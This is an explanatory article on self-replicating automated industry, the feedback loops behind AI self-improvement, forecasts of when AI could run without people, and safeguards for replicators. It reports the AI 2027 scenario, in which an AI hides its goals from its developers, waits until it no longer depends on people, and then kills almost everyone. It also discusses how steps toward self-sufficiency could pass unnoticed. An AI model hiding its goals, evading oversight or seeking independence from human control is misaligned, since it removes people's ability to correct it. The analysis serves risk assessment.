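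Some materials would run out earlier. The panels would use up today's known reserves of caesium and iodine after two or three doublings of world energy use, though seawater contains more iodine and other designs might not need caesium. By Binder's figures, the panels would use up all known copper resources, including deposits not yet worth mining, after covering a little over a quarter of the land, although he expects copper to become a limit only once they cover most of it.

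Waste heat is another limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Solar panels add relatively little, since the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight, but nuclear power adds new heat. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount into space, and this radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. If present energy use doubled six times and all of it came from nuclear power, the added heat would equal about 1% of the absorbed sunlight and warm the planet by roughly 0.6 °C. Three more doublings would bring the warming to about 5 °C, not counting effects such as melting ice that would increase it.

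Davidson and Hadshar estimate that growth could become extremely fast before reaching such limits. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10<sup>14</sup> humanoid robots at 100 watts each, a billion times as many as manufacturers had built. Reaching that number would take 30 doublings. If costs halve every three doublings, the doubling time falls from a year to a few hours.

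However, the one-year figure is for industry as a whole, including mines and factories, and industry is already far too large to grow a billionfold. Growing from present energy use to 5% of sunlight would take only about nine doublings. On the same experience curve, the doubling time would fall to about six weeks, and the nine doublings would take a little over four years instead of nine.

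## How would self-replicating production add to AI's own power?

Automated factories could supply AI systems with more chips, electricity, and robots to do physical work. More computing power would help AI develop better AI. With enough robots, AI systems might be able to keep their own hardware running, and people would then lose some of their leverage over AI.

### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways AI could speed up its own improvement. In the software loop, AI develops better training methods and data, which produce more capable AI. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and then runs on the better chips that result. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories.

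Automated factories would add to AI's power through the chip production loop, in which they make more chips for AI to run on. The loop includes everything a fab depends on, such as mines and power stations, so it would be an industrial explosion with chips as a main product and would need robots that can do nearly every job in industry.

Davidson and colleagues measure the possible gains in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency. If new software needs a tenth of the computing power to reach the same ability, effective compute rises tenfold without new chips.

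| Loop | Main delays | Largest possible gain in effective compute | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 10<sup>12</sup> | 50% |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt the fabs, then about a year to make as many chips as already exist | 10<sup>6</sup> | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build fabs | 10<sup>5</sup> | 80% |

The gains are rough estimates of how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits. For software, Davidson and colleagues assume that the first AI to match top human experts takes 10<sup>29</sup> calculations to train, while a person learns with about 10<sup>24</sup>. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore be a gain of 10<sup>5</sup>, and they guess that a further factor of 10<sup>7</sup> is possible. Of the 10<sup>6</sup> gain from better chips, a factor of about 100 could come from improving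 present types of chip. The rest would require approaching Landauer's limit, the least energy that an ordinary computer can use to erase one bit. The gain of 10<sup>5</sup> from making more chips relies on energy captured on Earth, and capturing all the Sun's output in space would multiply it by another 10<sup>9</sup>.

A gain of 10<sup>5</sup> takes about 17 doublings, or 17 years if the number of chips doubles annually. It takes 44 years if the number grows 30% a year, the rate at which ASML had planned to expand. The chip production loop would therefore start slowly, though better technology could speed it up later.

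The last column of the table gives the chance that each loop, working alone, would keep getting faster once AI did all the work. Suppose that every doubling of the total research ever done on software brings r doublings of efficiency. Suppose also that twice as efficient software lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same chips. For the next doubling of efficiency, the total research has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup>, but research now proceeds twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

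2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>

times as long as the one before. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 for r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, so progress accelerates. At 0.4, each takes 2.8 times as long, and progress soon slows to a crawl.

Factories have an advantage here because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. Any improvement in the technology then makes growth accelerate, as long as raw materials don't run out. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 90% with all three loops running, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war.

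### Why software may come first and then slow down

AI companies can automate their own software research more easily than anyone can automate a chip factory. Software research happens entirely on computers, and the companies can generate the training data themselves. Chip research is more varied, relies on skills that experts pass on to apprentices, and needs physical experiments to check the results. Running the whole supply chain also requires capable robots, which have improved more slowly than software.

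Software research still needs computers for its experiments, so a shortage of chips could slow it even when AI does the research. AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, includes such a shortage. In September 2027, a fictional American company runs 300,000 copies of an AI researcher, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Together they do as much thinking as 15 million people, but software progress is only about 50 times as fast as before, because there aren't enough chips for all the experiments. These figures are the scenario's own guesses.

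Training takes time too. The AI 2027 forecasters' earlier model left out the time needed to retrain an AI after each improvement in its algorithms. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added this time, which made very fast progress less likely in the model.

When software gains run out, further progress needs more or better chips, and the electricity to run them. Davidson and colleagues describe a "bumpy" scenario in which software improves rapidly, stalls after a gain of about 1,000-fold, and then depends on the chip industry for further progress. They estimate that an increase of that size in effective compute has recently brought an improvement comparable to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They add that few people have studied worlds in which AI far surpasses people only after a long industrial expansion.

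Some technologies depend on large experiments as well as chips, and Forethought points out that these might not advance faster until automated industry can build the laboratories. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the sceptical view, in which a shortage of computing slows the building of factories and the slow building prolongs the shortage. On this view, AI becomes a little more capable, automates a little more of the economy and gets a few more chips, and the whole process takes decades.

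### What AI would need to keep running without people

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR proposes a milestone that tests whether AI has closed the chip production loop. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could survive the sudden death of everyone on Earth and keep making more copies of itself indefinitely. The definition includes the chips, robots and factories as well as the AI models, so it describes closure of the whole industrial system behind AI.

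| Need | Work that someone has to do | What happens if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Deliver fuel, balance the grid, maintain power stations | Data centres shut down, perhaps within days |
| Repair | Replace failed pumps, cables and robot joints | Computing and production gradually decline |
| Spare parts | Make bearings, motors and transformers | Repairs stop when stocks run out |
| Chips | Run the fabs and all their suppliers | Computing declines as processors fail |
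| Mining | Supply quartz, copper, iron and other materials | Factories run out of inputs |
| Transport | Move fuel, ore and parts between sites | Each site has only what it has stored |
| Defence | Guard against sabotage, storms and accidents | One failure could shut down a whole region |

Growth would add to this list. Cotra thinks the AI systems could at first run more copies by making their software more efficient. Later they would have to build new fabs and power stations, replace scarce materials, and deal with pollution from their own industry. They would also need to prepare for rare disasters, such as a solar storm that damages the grid.

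Surviving takes much less production than rapid growth. If a tenth of all processors fail every year, an AI population has to make enough to replace that tenth to stay the same size. To double in a year, it would have to make eleven times as many. A self-sufficient population could therefore be small and use older chips, which are easier to make. It would still need at least one plant of every kind, including those that supply the fabs.

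### Forecasts of self-sufficiency

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, because doing so would let them produce more at lower cost. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

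The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, where he and Cotra compared forecasts, he gave it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen. Six years earlier, he had visited a company that made small delivery robots and expected them to be everywhere soon. They worked well but spread slowly, perhaps because of maintenance costs. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a robot that can do everything a person can to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable ones.

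Much of the disagreement is about what today's robots lack. Cotra thinks that their main weakness is control, which better AI could fix, and that existing bodies may be good enough for many jobs. Lee thinks the bodies themselves are too fragile and clumsy. Tesla and others have had trouble with robot hands, which supports Lee, but some robots do precise work with simple grippers, which supports Cotra.

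Cotra also thinks a very capable AI might skip humanoid robots and instead direct laboratory research on tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves from common materials. Lee expects that to take decades, if it works at all. Recent experiments in molecular manufacturing are a long way from such machines, but they provide little evidence about how fast a much more capable AI could work.

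A later post in Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, divides the path to full automation into stages. AI is adequate at a kind of work when it can make some progress without people, however slowly. Farm machinery fails this test because it would stand idle without people. AI reaches parity when losing the AI would do more damage than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where human advice makes a good computer player worse.

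Cotra expects AI to become adequate at AI research within a couple of years, if it isn't already. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy one more. After that, AI systems could learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate mines and chip factories. The main remaining task, making enough robots and putting AI in charge of them, would be very large because production would have to expand through the same supply chains that limit it today.

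The AI 2027 scenario reaches this stage much sooner. In mid-2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones where superintelligent AI plans the factories and tells human workers how to build them. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month, and their output doubles in less than a year. By early 2030, the zones fill large parts of the ocean. In mid-2030, the AI, which has hidden its real goals from its developers, kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains the date by saying that AI could act against people once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

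A million robots a month is the hardest part of this scenario to believe. Denain and Rivière found that the output of humanoids had been doubling every six months. Even if that continued, output would reach only about a million in all of 2028. The scenario also counts other kinds of robot, and assumes that superintelligent AI redesigns the robots and converts existing factories to make them. But those factories would still need gears, motors and chips to arrive in time.

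The forecasters have changed their dates several times:

- Before publication, Kokotajlo's median for the start of very rapid AI progress moved from 2027 to 2028. He kept the scenario in 2027 because he still considered that the single most likely year.
- In December 2025, the team moved its dates later, and Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, according to The Independent.
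- In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that point an AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI ones.
- By the middle of 2026, the team judged that AI was advancing at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

These revisions are mostly about software. If the later events slipped in the same proportion, the scenario's takeover would happen between early 2031 and late 2032. But robot production depends on different things and could easily slip further. The latest forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

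### Does dependence on people restrain AI?

If AI systems need people to make their chips, an AI that harmed those people would also harm itself. This could restrain an AI with dangerous goals for as long as the dependence lasted. People might keep this leverage for a decade or more, because only one company makes the most advanced lithography machines and fabs take years to build.

Tacit knowledge is a strong reason to expect AI to depend on people for a long time. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of work because it is profitable, and that more capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.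 Her reply depends on AI getting into the fabs while the specialists are still there. An AI that had to start without them would be in a much worse position, because each experiment in a fab can take months.

Another reason is that the last few tasks are scattered around the world. Lee mentions climbing a telephone pole to replace a cable and doing an awkward job at a mine in Chile. A robot might do 99% of the work at each site, but someone would still have to be there for the remaining 1%. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people and thinks that number could eventually fall to thousands. Lee thinks it would stay far higher until robots could do everything. Nobody has counted how many people are needed, and Cotra would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how the number changes.

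Wear also makes it harder to do without people, but only if repairs are expensive. Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because its elbow motor fails. If a robot pays for itself in six weeks, as Binder expects, it earns about a sixth of its price each week. A $30,000 robot would therefore be worth running if each weekly repair cost less than about $5,000. Binder's figure assumes that the robot works as well as a person, which today's robots can't do.

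The restraint is also weaker because AI systems could run on existing chips for years. If 10% of processors failed every year and nobody replaced them, about 35% would still work after ten years. If 5% failed every year, about 60% would. Better software could more than make up for these losses. If software became twice as efficient in a year while 10% of the chips failed, the remaining chips could run 1.8 times as many copies of an AI system as before. A stockpile of chips would not secure the electricity supply, however, because power stations need attention much sooner than chips need replacing.

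AI could also pay people to do the work, or force them to. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which AI makes all the important decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people would refuse. Cotra likewise thinks AI could hold power over the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks. In that case, AI would have a reason to keep people alive and working.

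The greatest weakness of the argument is that people may choose to end the dependence themselves. A fab would be hard to build in secret, because the buildings are huge and thousands of suppliers would know about it, but this visibility is a safeguard only if someone objects to the construction. In AI 2027, governments approve the robot factories because they want weapons and growth, investors pay for them, and displaced workers come for the high wages. The AI waits until the factories are finished. Cotra suggests watching for steps an AI would take towards self-sufficiency, but many of them would look like ordinary business investment.

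Even once robots could do every job, the chip supply would probably keep AI dependent on people for several more years, because new fabs and power stations take time to build. That dependence could plausibly last a decade or more if capable robots arrive late, if AI is slow to learn the tacit skills, or if governments keep people in essential jobs. It would be unwise to count on the chip supply alone to keep AI dependent for that long.

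### Power between and within countries

If two countries' automated industries double at the same rate, a head start multiplies the leader's relative output by

2<sup>lead / doubling time</sup>.

With a doubling time of one year, a two-year lead means four times the output. With a doubling time of six months it means 16 times, and with four years only 1.4 times. Forethought argues that a country leading in AI and robotics could therefore quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. The size of the starting industry matters just as much. With a one-year doubling time, if the country that starts two years late has four times as many factories as the leader started with, the two countries have equal output when it begins.

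This could favour different countries from those that lead in software. Davidson and colleagues expect that if software alone drove rapid AI progress, power would go to whoever owned the chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States, and might become concentrated in a single company. If progress also depended on better chips, countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have some influence. If it depended on building many more fabs, China and the Gulf states could play a large part, because they can expand industry quickly. Authoritarian governments might have an advantage because they can make people save more.

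Long supply chains spread power, because every essential supplier can refuse to cooperate. This check on power would weaken if one country or company achieved closure. A government with its own mines, fabs and robot factories would have less reason to listen to foreign suppliers.

A government with self-replicating production might also have less reason to listen to its own people. Governments now depend on citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army and police, and can sometimes be stopped when citizens refuse. AI 2027 warns that rulers with loyal AI could stay in power without regard to the law, the public or their former allies. In the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (Rodriguez, 2025), Kokotajlo said that whoever controls all the AI "does not need humans". He pointed out that if a few companies each ran millions of copies of one to three models, about ten artificial minds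 would make almost every decision.

States that live on oil revenue are an imperfect comparison, because they still need soldiers and officials, while a government with enough robots might not. Many of their governments need little from taxpayers and give them little say, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. This suggests that a country's institutions when the factories arrive could matter a lot.

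Governments might also take control of the AI companies. A reader of *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project wrote after AI 2027, doubted that a government that took superintelligence seriously would leave it under private control. Nationalisation would give elected officials more authority over AI, but it would also put the factories, the army and the most capable AI under the same leaders.

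### What people could gain

The same factories could make almost everyone much richer. Forethought expects cheap physical labour to help reduce hunger and disease, and to give everyone the material comfort that only the very wealthy have now. A country with few engineers or builders could get good housing, clean water and reliable electricity much sooner than it could train people to provide them. Robots could also take over dangerous work in mines and the heavy lifting in caring for the old.

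Medicine could benefit from more laboratories, more equipment and AI-designed experiments. But more factories wouldn't speed up some steps, such as waiting to see whether a drug causes harm after several years. Even in the AI 2027 scenario, where regulators approve new medicines at record speed, approval takes far longer than the AI needs to invent them.

Production alone would not end poverty. The world already grows enough food for everyone, and people go hungry mainly because they are poor or live in a war zone. If robots did nearly all the work, most people would need some way other than wages to get a share of the output. In AI 2040, every citizen gets a share through a dividend, and average wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans do paid work by the middle of that decade.

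None of these benefits requires AI that can survive without people. If robots did 99% of the work and people did the last 1%, living standards could rise enormously and people would keep their leverage over the system. But that last 1% would slow growth, so a company or country that automated it would overtake those that didn't.

### Safeguards designed for replicators

Engineers began to discuss how to control replicators long before AI could run factories. Their main concern was grey goo, a name that Eric Drexler used in 1986 for tiny machines that build copies of themselves from living matter and spread until they have consumed it. Robert Freitas calculated in 2000 that such machines would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere if their heat were to add no more than about 4 °C to global warming. A faster outbreak would be hotter and easier to detect.

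Several safeguards would prevent a replicator from spreading without permission. Ralph Merkle suggested broadcasting the instructions from outside. In von Neumann's terms, the machine has a constructor but no instruction tape, so it stops when the broadcast stops. Designers could also make it depend on a part or chemical that it can't make or find in nature. If they withhold it, copying ends when the supply runs out.

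Another safeguard is to stop replicators from passing on mutations, so that they cannot evolve. Before using its instructions, each machine could check them against a checksum, a short number calculated from the original text. It would not build from a damaged copy, so the mutation would not reach the next generation. A random error would get past a 64-bit checksum about once in 18 billion billion times.

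In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. A factory could contain vast numbers of tiny machines fixed in place, take in purified chemicals, and follow instructions from a computer. It could make the parts for another factory on command, but it could not move about, live off natural resources or evolve. Phoenix and Drexler thought governments should ban anything resembling grey goo, and that weapons made in such factories were a greater danger.

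These ideas work best when a person controls a simple machine from outside. In an AI-run industry, AI sends the instructions. People could still cut the connection or switch off the data centres, but if the same AI also ran the power grid and the food supply, doing so would seriously harm them.

Advanced chips are the obvious part to withhold, and governments already restrict their export, but the chip production loop is meant to make more of them. The designer of a single machine can choose a part that it will never be able to make. In an economy, a shortage of a part raises its price, so anyone who finds a way to make it can profit.

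A ban on variation would be even harder to apply, since companies retrain their models and redesign their factories. A checksum can confirm that a copy matches the original, but not that the original has safe goals.

Phoenix and Drexler's rule has a different problem because ordinary industry already complies with it. No steelworks or robot plant builds a copy of itself, but the whole set of factories can, so a ban on individual self-copying machines might do nothing to limit an industrial explosion.

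Limits on the whole system would fit the problem better. In the scenario AI 2040, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and governments negotiate severe limits on robot production. Inspectors could count large factories, fabs and power stations more easily than they could inspect an AI's goals. The scenario's limits are loose by present standards, since they still allow the world economy to grow 200-fold in ten years, doubling about every 16 months.
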